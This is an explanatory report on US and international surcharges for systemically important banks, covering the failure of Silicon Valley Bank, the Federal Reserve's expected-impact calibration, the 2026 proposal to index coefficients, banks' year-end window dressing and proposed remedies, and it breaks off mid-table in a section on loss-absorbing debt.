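Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It had about $209 billion of assets at the end of 2022, according to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors. Those assets, roughly €200 billion, would earn it about 18 points for size against the end-2024 sample total. That would add less than 4 points to its overall score, and a bank needs 130 to be designated. US banks of similar size scored between 14 and 25 in the Office of Financial Research's data.

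California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023. Two days later, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion of assets. Neither was on the FSB's list, as Quartz noted at the time. US law normally requires the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to handle a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, and forbids it to protect deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit if that would add to the fund's losses. The law allows an exception if the Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, finds that following the rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must first recommend the exception, each by a two-thirds vote.

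The secretary invoked this systemic risk exception for both banks on 12 March, and the FDIC then protected all their depositors. The FDIC estimates that it absorbed $16.7 billion of losses that uninsured depositors would otherwise have taken, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026).

The decision does not prove that the score was wrong. That week, Marketplace's *Regulators designated SVB and Signature Bank as systemic risks* (2023) reported that some economists doubted SVB's failure was systemic. The legal test also concerned the effects of making uninsured depositors take losses, which is narrower than the full harm from the bank's failure. GAO found that withdrawals from banks outside the largest 25 slowed in the week after the failures and stabilised the following week. It concluded that the intervention had probably helped, but could not say what would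 have happened without it.

The authorities worried mainly about other banks. Treasury staff described the danger of runs on uninsured deposits as a threat to stability that extended beyond a few regional banks. At the end of 2021, uninsured deposits made up 80% of all deposits at SVB and 82% at Signature. When SVB failed, depositors at other banks had reason to ask whether their own money was safe, even if their bank had never lent to SVB. The interconnectedness indicators miss this kind of link because they count financial claims between institutions.

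Donohue, Feierstein and Crane (2023), in *The Fall of Silicon Valley Bank*, found that SVB's reported systemic risk indicators were well above those of US banks in the same size class, especially for short-term wholesale funding. That funding counts in one of the two US calculations but not in the Basel Committee's score. A lower cutoff might also have included more banks of this size. Money and Banking cites work by Passmore and von Hafften that implies a cutoff between 16 and 52, under which 12 to 22 of the 40 US banks would have been designated instead of eight.

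Neither change would fully capture contagion among similar banks. The failure of a bank like SVB would do far more harm if ten other banks relied on the same kind of nervous depositor than if most other banks had stable, insured deposits, but the bank's score could be identical in both cases. A score for a single firm could include some measure of its resemblance to others, and ΔCoVaR already captures common exposures if they have affected share prices in the past. But if ten banks share a weakness, any of them might start the run, so regulators would have to give all ten a high score. They could instead set a rule for every bank that relies heavily on uninsured deposits, provided they recognised the weakness in time.

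## How much extra capital should a designated bank hold?

To turn a bank's systemic score into a capital requirement, a regulator has to estimate how much each extra unit of capital lowers the bank's chance of failing, and decide how much expected harm is tolerable. The data for the estimate are limited, but the decision about harm affects the surcharge even more. For a bank like JPMorgan Chase, published estimates of the right surcharge range from less than its current surcharge to more than 20% of risk-weighted assets.

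### Making expected harm equal

In its 2015 white paper, the Federal Reserve compares each G-SIB with a reference bank, a large bank that is not a G-SIB. The surcharge should make the expected harm from the two banks equal. The Fed calls this harm expected impact.

Suppose a G-SIB's failure would do H times as much harm as the reference bank's. Both banks have the ordinary capital ratio k, and the G-SIB adds a surcharge s. If P is the yearly probability of failure at a given capital ratio, the rule is:

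P(k + s) × H = P(k)

The next step is to link capital to failure. Small losses are common and very large ones are rare. Assume that the chance of losing more than x% of risk-weighted assets in a year is proportional to e^(−x/b), where a larger b means that big losses are more common. A bank fails when losses push its capital ratio from k down to some failure point f, so P(k) is proportional to e^(−(k − f)/b). Putting this into the rule gives:

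e^(−(k + s − f)/b) × H = e^(−(k − f)/b)

e^(−s/b) = 1/H

s = b × ln H

Both k and f cancel out, so the regulator doesn't need to know the capital ratio at which a bank would fail. The cancellation depends on the assumed shape of the loss curve.

With invented values of 1.5% for b and 4 for H, the surcharge is 1.5% × ln 4, or about 2.1%. Each extra 1.04 percentage points of capital halves the chance of failure, so a bank whose failure would do four times the harm needs twice that much extra capital to cut its chance of failure to a quarter.

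To estimate b, the Fed took yearly returns on risk-weighted assets for the 50 largest US bank holding companies in each quarter from 1987 to 2014. It fitted a curve to the worst 5% of results:

Return = 2.18 × ln(q) − 4.36

Here q is the percentage of results that were at least that bad. Banks lost at least 4.36% of their risk-weighted assets in the worst 1% of cases, and at least about 9.4% in the worst 0.1%. The Fed's b is therefore 2.18%, which means that about 1.5 percentage points of extra capital halves the chance of failure. With H at 4, the surcharge rises from 2.1% to 3.0%.

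The Fed calculates H by dividing the bank's systemic score by the reference bank's. JPMorgan Chase scored an estimated 473 in 2015 on the Fed's version of the Basel formula. With a reference score of 130, its H is 3.6 and its surcharge is 2.8%, slightly more than the 2.5% for that score under the Basel buckets.

### What moves the answer

The Fed considered four reference banks. The table shows the resulting surcharges for the highest- and lowest-scoring US G-SIBs. Each range reflects statistical uncertainty in b, which the Fed estimated to be between about 1.9 and 2.4.

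| Reference bank | Reference score | JPMorgan Chase (score 473) | State Street (score 146) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with $50 billion of assets | 3 | 9.6–12.4% | 7.4–9.6% |
| Bank with $250 billion of assets | 23 | 5.7–7.4% | 3.5–4.5% |
| Highest-scoring US bank that is not a G-SIB | 51 | 4.2–5.5% | 2.0–2.6% |
| Bank exactly at the G-SIB cutoff | 130 | 2.5–3.2% | 0.2–0.3% |

The choice of reference bank can quadruple JPMorgan Chase's surcharge, while the uncertainty in b changes it by about a quarter. Each option had a precedent, since Congress had used $50 billion in assets as the threshold for stricter standards in the Dodd-Frank Act, and the Fed's own rules already treated banks above $250 billion differently.

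The Fed chose a cutoff score of 130 mainly because it matched the international standard. No US bank scored between 51 and 146, so a cutoff of 52 would have produced the same list of eight G-SIBs, but it would have raised each bank's surcharge under the formula by 2 percentage points.

Government rescues reduced the losses recorded in the data, and banks that failed dropped out of the sample before their final losses appeared. But stricter rules since the crisis should make large losses less common. The Fed admitted that it could not measure either effect and assumed that they roughly cancel out.

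The Fed also assumed that a bank with twice the score would do twice the harm, though it thought the true figure was higher. Selling a very large portfolio quickly, for instance, pushes prices down more than proportionately. If harm grew with the score raised to the power of 1.5, every surcharge from the formula would be 1.5 times as large, and JPMorgan Chase's would be 4.2% instead of 2.8%. Partly for this reason, the Fed used score bands of equal width, so that the surcharge rises steadily instead of flattening out as the logarithm does. It also set a minimum of 1%, which is why State Street's requirement was well above the 0.2–0.3% in the last row.

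A regulator could instead add capital until the cost to borrowers outweighed the benefit of fewer crises. The Federal Reserve cites a Basel Committee study whose results could imply a surcharge of up to 6% on this basis. The Federal Reserve preferred to equalise expected harm because it had to reduce risks to financial stability under the Dodd-Frank Act, and because it could not estimate costs and benefits precisely enough for individual banks. It also rejected a surcharge that would cancel out the cheaper borrowing banks enjoy when lenders expect a rescue, again because it could not make precise enough estimates.

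### Too small or too large?

In *Are Basel's Capital Surcharges for Global Systemically Important Banks Too Small?*, Passmore and von Hafften (2017) reworked the surcharge calculation by asking how much capital G-SIBs would need to survive a crisis like that of 2007–09 without a bailout. They concluded that the Basel surcharges are too low.

They changed three things. They lowered the reference score from 130 to 52 to be 95% confident of catching every bank that belongs on the list, since scores measure harm imperfectly. They estimated losses using only large banks' returns from 2008–2013. They also added a charge for banks whose short-term funding exceeds 10% of risk-weighted assets, since such banks are more likely to fail. For a bank in the lowest Basel bucket, which has a 1% surcharge, the lower reference score adds 1.75 percentage points and the 2008–2013 loss data add 2. If the short-term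 funding charge applies, it adds 3.5, for a total surcharge of 8.25%.

The table gives their three sets of estimates. In each pair, the second figure is for banks with heavy short-term funding.

| Basel bucket | Basel surcharge | Optimistic | Best estimate | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% / 1.5% | 4.75% / 8.25% | 10.0% / 18.75% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 4.0% / 5.75% | 7.75% / 13.25% | 12.75% / 24.25% |

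The optimistic set keeps the reference score at 130 and uses the low end of the loss estimates, assuming that other post-crisis rules work well. Even then, only a bank in the lowest bucket with little short-term funding would keep its present surcharge. The pessimistic set uses a reference score of 16, the lowest in the Basel sample. On the best estimate, the world's large banks would have needed at least €175 billion more common equity in 2015. In the published version, Passmore and von Hafften (2019) put the increase at 3 to 8.25 percentage points, with more for banks that rely on short-term funding.

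Much of the difference from the Fed's figures comes from the choice of years. The Fed's data cover nearly three decades, most of them calm, whereas 2008–2013 was mostly crisis and its aftermath. The shorter period is useful for estimating what a bank needs to survive another crisis, but it overstates how often large losses happen in an ordinary year. The economists acknowledge that they left out the effect of higher capital on lending, so their figures show how much capital would rule out rescues, not whether requiring that much would be worthwhile. Later work tried to make these choices less arbitrary. *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge* (Jiron, Passmore and Werman, 2021) re-estimated both the probability of default and the reference bank.

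The banks use the Fed's formula to argue for a lower surcharge. Since 2019, the Fed has required US G-SIBs to have long-term debt that can absorb losses when they fail, as part of their total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC). The Financial Services Forum (2025) assumes that this debt makes a G-SIB 30% less likely to fail and reduces the harm from failure by 10%. Expected harm is then 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, of what it was. The surcharge needed to bring expected harm down to the reference bank's level therefore falls by about 1 percentage point (2.18 × ln(0.63) ≈ −1). The Forum then takes off a further 25% to account for liquidity rules, which make banks keep cash and other assets they can sell quickly.

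The logic is sound, since anything that reduces expected harm should reduce the surcharge. The 30% and 10% figures are harder to defend, because no US G-SIB has yet failed with this debt in place. The liquidity discount also counts the liquidity rules twice. The Fed had already included them among the improvements it set against the losses hidden by government rescues, and the discount subtracts them again without adding those losses back.

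The Forum and the Bank Policy Institute, another group that represents banks, have jointly argued for an even larger cut. The Financial Services Forum's *Five Questions for the Federal Reserve on the GSIB Surcharge* puts the cut at about 1¾ percentage points. Updating the formula for economic growth accounts for only 0.19 of that. On the Fed's curve, removing the other 1.56 percentage points doubles a bank's chance of failure, so expected harm would stay the same only if something else had already halved it.

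### The two American methods

A US G-SIB calculates its surcharge in two ways and must meet the higher result. Method 1 is the Basel formula with small differences, and it also determines which banks are G-SIBs. Method 2 changes two parts of Method 1.

Method 2 drops the substitutability category and puts short-term wholesale funding in its place. Banks that rely on such funding can lose it within days. They may then have to sell assets in a hurry, which lowers prices and causes losses for everyone else who owns similar assets. The present formula is:

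Funding score = 350 × weighted short-term wholesale funding ÷ risk-weighted assets

Funding gets more weight if it falls due sooner or comes from lenders who are more likely to withdraw it. A bank with $200 billion of weighted funding and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets gets 70 points. This category can change how banks rank. In the Fed's 2015 estimates, Goldman Sachs scored below Bank of America on method 1, by 248 to 311, but above it on method 2, by 585 to 559.

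Method 2 also replaces the changing worldwide totals with fixed coefficients, which the Fed derived from the average of those totals for 2012 and 2013. It multiplies each of the other indicators by its coefficient, so a bank's score depends only on its own figures.

The Fed designed method 2 to produce higher surcharges. Federal Reserve staff (2015) told the board that the higher level reflects the capital needed to make a G-SIB's expected impact equal to that of a large bank that is not a G-SIB. Much of the increase comes from the choice of reference score. No bank scored between 85 and 213 under method 2, and the Fed put the reference bank at 100, near the bottom of that gap. Under method 1, it had chosen a number near the top of the gap. It justified the difference by citing the danger of short-term funding and its duty under US law to protect financial stability. JPMorgan Chase scored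 857 under method 2 in 2015, which means a surcharge of 4.7% under the formula and 4.5% under the bands.

The gap between American and international requirements has grown since then. JPMorgan Chase's US surcharge is double its Basel surcharge, according to Migliorato (2025), in *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed’s G-Sib scoring*. Its Basel surcharge is 2.5%, so its US surcharge is 5%. Based on the Fed's loss curve, the additional 2.5 percentage points make the bank about a third as likely to fail as it would be with the Basel surcharge alone. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reported in December that six US banks face higher surcharges under US rules than under Basel rules.

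### How growth raises a fixed-coefficient score

Some of the widening has little to do with danger. A hypothetical bank gets 500 points from the indicators with fixed coefficients and 100 from funding, and its score of 600 brings a surcharge of 3%. Suppose the economy, this bank and every other bank grow by 5% a year for ten years, inflation included.

| | Start | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Points from fixed-coefficient indicators | 500 | 814 |
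| Points from funding (a ratio) | 100 | 100 |
| Method 2 score | 600 | 914 |
| Method 2 surcharge | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Method 1 score | unchanged | unchanged |

The bank's surcharge has risen by half, even though the bank is no larger relative to the economy. Under the 2015 derivation, the surcharge should depend on the ratio of the bank's score to the reference bank's. A real reference bank would have grown too, but the rule holds its score at 100.

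From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the combined method 2 scores of the eight US G-SIBs rose by 18%, while their method 1 scores fell by 3%. The Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* objects that method 2 penalises banks for growing in line with the economy. It adds that the Fed promised in 2015 to re-evaluate the rule periodically but did not do so until 2026. The Forum's *To Infinity and Beyond* points out that if requirements always rose with a bank's size, every bank's requirement would eventually exceed 100% of its assets. These points support adjusting the coefficients, but they don't establish by how much.

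Returning to shares of a worldwide total would create a different problem, because those shares stay the same if all banks grow much faster than the economy. Linking the coefficients to national income avoids both problems. A bank that grows with the economy keeps its score, and scores rise if the banking sector outgrows the economy.

### The March 2026 proposal

In March 2026 the Fed proposed to make this link, after first lowering the coefficients. Its *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) would divide the fixed coefficients by 1.2, which would cut the points they produce by about 17%. The figure comes from the 20-percentage-point gap between the growth of method 2 scores and the growth of method 1 scores after 2019.

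The Fed would then adjust the coefficients every year by the growth of US gross domestic product (GDP), not adjusted for inflation. It would use a three-year average to smooth out sudden changes. If that average fell, the coefficients would stay unchanged, so that a recession would not raise banks' requirements when their losses were mounting.

The Fed would also change the funding indicator by multiplying the dollar amount of weighted short-term funding by a coefficient, without dividing by risk-weighted assets. It would set the coefficient so that funding makes up 20% of the eight banks' combined scores. The Fed intended that share in 2015, but because it had little data at the time, the actual share has been about 30%. The proposal would also average some indicators over the year and narrow the bands.

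The Fed estimates that the whole package would cut method 2 scores by 22%, with the coefficients and the funding indicator contributing about equally. Surcharges would fall by 0.4 percentage points on average, and the eight banks would need $23 billion less capital to meet them. For two of the eight, method 1 would then give the higher result.

On the Fed's 2015 curve, a bank that actually reduced its capital ratio by 0.4 percentage points would become about 20% more likely to fail in a given year. The Fed acknowledges that lower requirements could make the banks and the financial system less resilient, but it also expects them to reduce banks' funding costs and allow more lending.

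The Fed estimated three alternatives as well, which differ from the proposal only in how they adjust the coefficients.

| Adjustment to the coefficients | Method 2 scores, total | Average surcharge (percentage points) | Surcharge capital, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal: divide by 1.2 | −22% | −0.4 | −10% |
| Consumer prices since 2015 | −30% | −0.6 | −18% |
| Latest worldwide totals, as in 2015 | −17% | −0.3 | −2.4% |
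| Growth in the reference bank's score | −33% | −0.7 | −22% |

Repeating the 2015 method with new data would leave total surcharge capital almost unchanged. Updating the reference bank follows most directly from the expected-impact formula and would cut the total by more than a fifth, but the Fed considered its estimates of the reference bank's score too imprecise to support this approach. The smallest and largest cuts differ by roughly $45 billion, entirely because of the choice of method.

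### The comments on the proposal

The comment period closed in June 2026. The Financial Services Forum and the Bank Policy Institute wanted the Fed to index the coefficients fully from 2012, when the data behind them begin. This would be a much bigger change. The consumer price index in the Fed's analysis rose by 34% between December 2015 and December 2024, and GDP grew about 2 percentage points a year faster, or around 60% in total. Indexing from 2015 would therefore mean dividing the coefficients by about 1.6, and indexing from 2012 would mean dividing them by even more.

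The Forum and the Institute have found an inconsistency, since the Fed would use GDP for future adjustments but a comparison with method 1 for the past. GDP is the better measure of how much damage the US economy can absorb. But indexing back to 2012 would restore the original level of the surcharges, which is desirable only if that level was right. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposed any cut. Passmore and von Hafften's estimates support that position, although they compared their figures with the Basel surcharges, not the higher American ones.

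*Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America opposed the proposal to remove risk-weighted assets from the calculation of the funding indicator, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. Their positions match their interests. Suppose two banks each have $200 billion of weighted short-term funding, but one has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and the other has $400 billion. They now score 70 and 175, respectively. Under the proposal their scores would be equal, so the bank with fewer risk-weighted assets would gain at the other's expense.

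The dollar amount of short-term funding is the better measure of the harm a bank's failure would do, because $200 billion of forced sales depresses prices by the same amount whatever else the seller owns. Under the present ratio, a bank can also lower its score by adding risky assets while its short-term funding stays the same. The ratio is more informative about how likely a bank is to suffer a run, and Passmore and von Hafften used one for that purpose. The surcharge formula uses the score as a measure of harm, so the Fed's change fits its own framework. But the change would make the surcharge less sensitive to a bank's dependence on funding that can disappear quickly.

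On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that completing the rule would help banks plan their capital with more certainty. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that the Fed was preparing to finalise it. No final rule had appeared by 5 December, and the 2015 coefficients remained in force.

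## How do banks change their behaviour to lower their scores?

A designated bank can lower its surcharge by cutting back the business that raises its score. If the cut lasts, the bank's failure would do less harm, which is what regulators hope for. But a bank can also shrink for a few days around the year-end reporting date and grow back in January. This practice, called window dressing, lowers the bank's capital requirement even though its failure would do as much harm as before on almost every day of the year. Researchers have found strong evidence that G-SIBs do this, and weaker evidence that designation has permanently reduced their systemic importance.

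### What a bank can shrink for a few days

For most of the thirteen indicators, a bank reports the amount outstanding on the last day of its financial year, usually 31 December. The exceptions are payments, underwriting and trading volume, which are totals for the whole year. Much of a bank's business with other financial firms lasts only a day or two, so the bank can reduce it briefly at year-end, which it cannot do with its mortgages.

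In a repurchase agreement, or repo, one firm sells securities to another and agrees to buy them back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. This works as a loan with the securities as collateral. A bank that wants a smaller balance sheet on 31 December can let these deals lapse that evening and resume them in January. It can do the same with unsecured overnight loans to and from other banks.

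A small amount of overnight business can matter to a bank's score because it counts under several indicators. Suppose a bank borrows €18 billion overnight from foreign banks and lends the money to other foreign banks. The lending adds to its total exposures, its claims on foreigners and its assets within the financial system. The borrowing adds to its liabilities to foreigners and its liabilities within the financial system. Based on the sample totals for the end of 2024, the borrowing and lending together add about 4 points to the bank's score.

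Derivatives are also easy to reduce. In an interest rate swap, two parties exchange fixed for variable interest payments. Large dealers hold many swaps that offset each other. Specialist firms find sets of contracts that cancel out across several dealers, and the dealers then terminate them, which is called compression. Notional amounts can fall by trillions while each dealer's net risk hardly changes, and new trades raise them again over the following months.

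A bank just above the lower edge of its bucket gains most from reducing its score. For example, a bank that scores 333 is three points above the lower edge of bucket 3. If it loses 4 points, it drops into bucket 2 and, with €800 billion of risk-weighted assets, needs €4 billion less CET1. If CET1 costs 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing, the bank saves €200 million a year. Giving up the €18 billion of overnight lending for five days, at an annual profit margin of 0.1 percentage points, would cost it about €250,000. A bank that scores 390 would have to lose 61 points to get the same reduction in CET1.

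### Evidence from year-end figures

The clearest American evidence concerns derivatives. *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2020) examined how US G-SIBs' indicators change in the fourth quarter. The notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives fell by 13.4%. Total exposures fell by 0.8%, too little to distinguish from chance, and liabilities within the financial system rose by 4%.

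A bank with €40 trillion of derivatives that cut them by 13.4% would lower its score by almost 5 points, enough to move the bank with a score of 333 into the bucket below. In a longer paper, Berry and colleagues (2021) showed that the fourth-quarter drop is larger at G-SIBs than at other US banks, that it grew after the surcharges began, and that it comes mostly from interest rate swaps. The comparison over time matters because big dealers might already have been reducing their swaps before the end of each year when the surcharges began. It has to use other records of derivatives, since banks started reporting the indicators quarterly only after the surcharges were in place.

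European banks lower their scores by temporarily shrinking several parts of their balance sheets at year-end, a practice known as window dressing. In *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) found that G-SIBs in the European Union cut their derivatives and their lending to and borrowing from other financial firms. The cuts were large enough for some banks to reduce their surcharges or avoid designation. In *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?*, Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2018) at the European Central Bank asked whether business in capital markets makes window dressing easier. Their later work found that banks cut more at year-end when they have more to gain and when their balance sheets are easier to adjust.

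Banks have other reasons to shrink in December. Clients trade less over the holidays, and some governments tax banks on their year-end balance sheets. To separate these effects from that of the surcharge, researchers compare G-SIBs with other banks. *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* (Pliszka and Schlam, 2025), a paper from Germany's central bank, made this comparison for a worldwide sample. It found that G-SIBs cut the exposures that count towards their surcharge by roughly twice as much as other banks did, and reversed the cuts early the next year.

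If the other banks' cuts show how much a G-SIB would cut without a surcharge, about half of a G-SIB's year-end reduction is window dressing. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that the Basel Committee, in its own research, also attributes around half of the year-end contractions to window dressing by G-SIBs.

G-SIBs might shrink more than other banks in December simply because they have bigger trading businesses, which weakens the comparison between the two groups. But Pliszka and Schlam also found the largest cuts at G-SIBs close to a bucket threshold or with high surcharges. Holidays and taxes cannot easily explain why a bank with a score of 333, near a threshold, would shrink more than one with a score of 390.

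### How one bank's cut raises another's score

Naylor (2024) points out that window dressing by a few banks can change the capital requirements of all of them, because scores are shares of a total. Suppose eleven banks have €40 trillion of derivatives each, and ten of them cut their books by 13.4% at year-end. The sample total falls from about €716 trillion to €662 trillion. Each of the ten loses 2.4 points, about half of what it would have lost by acting alone. The eleventh bank, which changed nothing, gains 3 points. If it would otherwise have scored 327, it now scores 330 and needs more capital.

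A bank therefore has a reason to window dress even if it would prefer that nobody did. The fixed coefficients in the American method 2 avoid this problem, but they also let each bank keep the full benefit of its own cut.

### Money markets at the end of the year

Cancelling offsetting swaps does little harm. Withdrawing from repo markets is more disruptive, because other firms depend on banks to pass cash and securities between them. For example, a money market fund may lend cash to a bank overnight, and the bank may lend it on to a hedge fund. If the bank stops doing this on 31 December, the money market fund has to put its cash elsewhere and the hedge fund has to find another lender that evening.

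Interest rates can move sharply as a result. The main US benchmark for overnight loans secured on government bonds rose from 2.46% on 28 December 2018 to 3.00% on 31 December. In the euro area, rates have often fallen instead. Investors there compete for government bonds to hold in place of cash, and at times they have accepted deeply negative rates to get them.

*Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, a study of repo markets by economists at the European Central Bank, notes that such volatility can also interfere with monetary policy and that the published figures make banks look more resilient than they are.

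The G-SIB score is only one cause of these movements. European banks have calculated their leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures without risk weights, from figures at the end of each quarter, so they have a reason to shrink in March, June and September too. American banks calculate theirs largely from daily averages, which may help explain why the American evidence is mostly about derivatives while the European evidence includes ordinary lending.

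### Reductions that last

JPMorgan Chase made the best-known lasting reduction in its score. The Federal Reserve's proposed rule implied a 4.5% surcharge for the bank, and in early 2015 JPMorgan began charging some large clients fees to reduce its non-operational deposits, which count as short-term wholesale funding. These deposits are money that financial firms leave at a bank beyond what they need for payments and similar services.

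In his letter to shareholders for 2015, Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, reported that it had cut these deposits by about $200 billion, Level 3 assets by $22 billion and the notional amount of derivatives by $15 trillion. He estimated that the surcharge had fallen to 3.5%. With risk-weighted assets of about $1.5 trillion, the bank therefore needed about $15 billion less capital.

The deposit reduction was a lasting change, since Method 2 uses an average for short-term wholesale funding and a week-long cut would have barely lowered the score. Whether it made the whole system safer depends on where the money went. A smaller bank that took in the deposits would have become more exposed to a run, but its failure would have done less damage than JPMorgan Chase's.

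JPMorgan Chase also stood to gain a larger cut in its surcharge than the Fed's expected-impact formula justified. To lower the surcharge by a full percentage point, to 3.5%, the bank had to reduce its estimated score from 857 to between 630 and 729. The formula justifies a cut of between 0.35 and 0.67 points for such a fall, but the Fed had deliberately made its surcharge steps steeper than the formula implied. The bank's surcharge has since risen to 5%.

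Studies of many banks find smaller or less consistent changes. Violon, Durant and Toader (2020) followed 97 large banks from 2005 to 2016 and compared those that the FSB designated with the rest. Designated banks slowed the growth of their balance sheets, which improved their leverage ratios. Other factors may explain part of the slowdown, since the crisis hit the largest banks hard and regulators introduced several new rules at the same time.

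Goel, Lewrick and Mathur (2021), in *Does regulation only bite the less profitable?*, found that less profitable G-SIBs reduced their systemic importance compared with banks of similar profitability outside the framework, while more profitable G-SIBs kept growing at a similar pace to their peers. A profitable bank gives up more income when it shrinks, and it can build up capital more easily by retaining its earnings.

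The surcharge may still be working, since the expected harm from a bank's failure falls whether the bank shrinks or adds capital. But it has not led the most successful banks to become easier to replace or wind down.

Migueis and Peirce (2025) found limited evidence that banks manage their growth to stay below a threshold. In an international sample, banks close to a threshold slowed the growth of their liabilities within the financial system, their underwriting, and their trading and available-for-sale securities. Under the American method 2, being close to a threshold was somewhat associated with slower growth in the same securities and in short-term wholesale funding. With a dozen indicators to test, a few such associations could arise by chance. The test could also miss reductions made by G-SIBs in general, including those in the middle of a bucket, because it compares banks near a threshold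 with banks further away.

### Whether borrowers lost credit

A bank can also respond to a surcharge by lending less to companies, since these loans carry high risk weights and so require a lot of capital. *GSIB surcharges and bank lending* (Favara, Ivanov and Rezende, 2021) uses detailed US data on corporate loans to test whether companies that borrowed from several banks received less from those with higher surcharges. Comparing loans to the same company matters because G-SIBs' customers might happen to want less credit, which would make a simple comparison of banks misleading.

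The surcharge led the most systemically important banks to lend less to companies, but the companies' total borrowing did not fall, because less important banks lent them more. Regulators might welcome this shift, as the failure of any one lender then matters less.

The result is reassuring mainly for companies with a choice of lenders. A small firm whose only bank knows its business well would find it harder to switch, and comparisons of different banks' lending to the same company leave such firms out. The years after 2015 were also fairly calm, so other banks had room to lend. In a recession, they might be short of capital too. Violon and her co-authors found no harm to lending by G-SIBs in their international sample, which suggests that any overall effect was modest.

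### Averaging over the year

The simplest remedy for window dressing is to stop relying on figures from a single day. According to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB "Window Dressing"*, the Basel Committee proposed in 2024 to average most indicators over the year, and it preferred daily figures to month-end or quarter-end ones.

The choice of frequency matters a great deal. The bank at 333 needs to lower its score by 4 points:

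| Figures in the average | Cut needed if the bank shrinks once a year | Other way to lower the average by 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end only | 4 points | None needed |
| Four quarter-ends | 16 points | Cut 4 points at each quarter-end |
| Twelve month-ends | 48 points | Cut 4 points at each month-end |
| About 250 working days | 200 points for five days | Cut 4 points all year |

Month-end averaging would not deter this bank. If each episode costs €250,000, shrinking twelve times a year would cost €3 million, still far less than the €200 million it saves. Month-end averaging would also spread the disruption in money markets across the year. With daily averaging, the bank would have to give up the overnight business permanently, at a cost of about €18 million a year. It would still save money overall, but the reduction would last all year.

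The main objection to daily averages is the work involved. Banks estimate the value of Level 3 assets with their own models, and few do so thoroughly every day. To report claims on foreigners, a bank has to combine records from subsidiaries in many countries. Banks that are not G-SIBs would have to do this work too, because their figures are part of the totals. If only G-SIBs reported averages, the committee would divide a yearly average by a total that included some year-end figures.

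These costs are a better reason to allow exceptions than to keep year-end reporting. Large US banks already calculate daily averages of their balance-sheet assets for the leverage ratio. The committee could ask for daily figures where banks have them and accept monthly ones for assets that are slow to value and hard to sell, such as Level 3 assets. Banks can't easily get rid of these for a week, so reporting them more often would add little.

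The industry also questioned whether banks were window dressing. In a joint response with two other trade associations, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) called the practice "perceived" window dressing. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), which took part in the response, asked for a common minimum standard and, like the Financial Services Forum, wanted countries to wait for the committee before setting their own averaging rules. That request has merit, but the doubts about window dressing are harder to defend, given the cuts near bucket thresholds.

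The Basel Committee adopted its final amendments on window dressing in October 2026. In the United States, banks report the indicators every quarter, but the surcharge depends on 31 December figures for most indicators. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve withdrew a 2023 proposal and proposed using annual averages for certain indicators, explicitly to weaken the incentive for temporary cuts at year-end.

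### Narrower bands

Averaging means that a bank must sustain a reduction to lower its score, but the reward can still be out of proportion. The bank with a score of 333 could release €4 billion of capital by lowering its score by about 1%. Narrower score bands, with smaller steps in the capital requirement, would bring the reward closer to the reduction in harm.

The Fed's 2023 proposal had bands 20 points wide, with surcharge steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. The next table applies both designs to the same bank, assuming its surcharge starts at 2% and its risk-weighted assets stay at €800 billion.

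| Cut in score | New score | Capital released, 100-point bands (€bn) | Capital released, 20-point bands (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 329 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 24 points | 309 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 64 points | 269 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 points | 233 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Under the wide bands, the bank gains nothing from cutting more than 4 points unless it can cut at least 104, whereas under the narrow ones it keeps gaining as it shrinks. With narrow bands, a growing bank also faces a series of small increases instead of one large one, so it has less reason to keep its score at 329.

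Narrow bands without averaging would not stop window dressing. The bank at 333 would still save €40 million a year with a few days' effort, and more banks would be a few points above an edge. Narrow bands would also make requirements change more often. A bank whose score moves by 10 points from year to year would cross the edge of a 20-point band about half the time, compared with a tenth of the time for a 100-point band. But each change would be a fifth as large, so the bank could meet it from ordinary profits more easily than a sudden jump of half a percentage point.

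The Fed's 2026 proposal would smooth the surcharge steps only for method 2. The Basel buckets would stay as wide as they are, so a European or Asian bank with a score of 333 would still have a reason to cut it by 4 points to drop into a lower bucket.

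## What else must designated banks do, and has it made them safer?

Besides meeting the surcharge, a G-SIB must have long-term debt that authorities can turn into shares, and it must help the authorities plan for its failure. These banks have far more capital than they did in 2012, and investors seem less confident that governments will rescue them. But when Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a state-backed sale instead of using the prepared plan.

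### Turning debt into shares

Total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC) must equal at least 18% of a G-SIB's risk-weighted assets and at least 6.75% of its total exposures. China's largest banks have until 2028 to reach these levels. The surcharge and other capital buffers come on top of the 18%.

An invented bank has $1,000 billion of assets, $600 billion of risk-weighted assets and $1,200 billion of total exposures. The first test requires $108 billion of TLAC and the second $81 billion, so the first applies. Buffers of 4% of risk-weighted assets add $24 billion, for a total of $132 billion, half of it CET1 and half long-term debt. The bank then loses $66 billion.

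| $bn | Before the loss | After the loss | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
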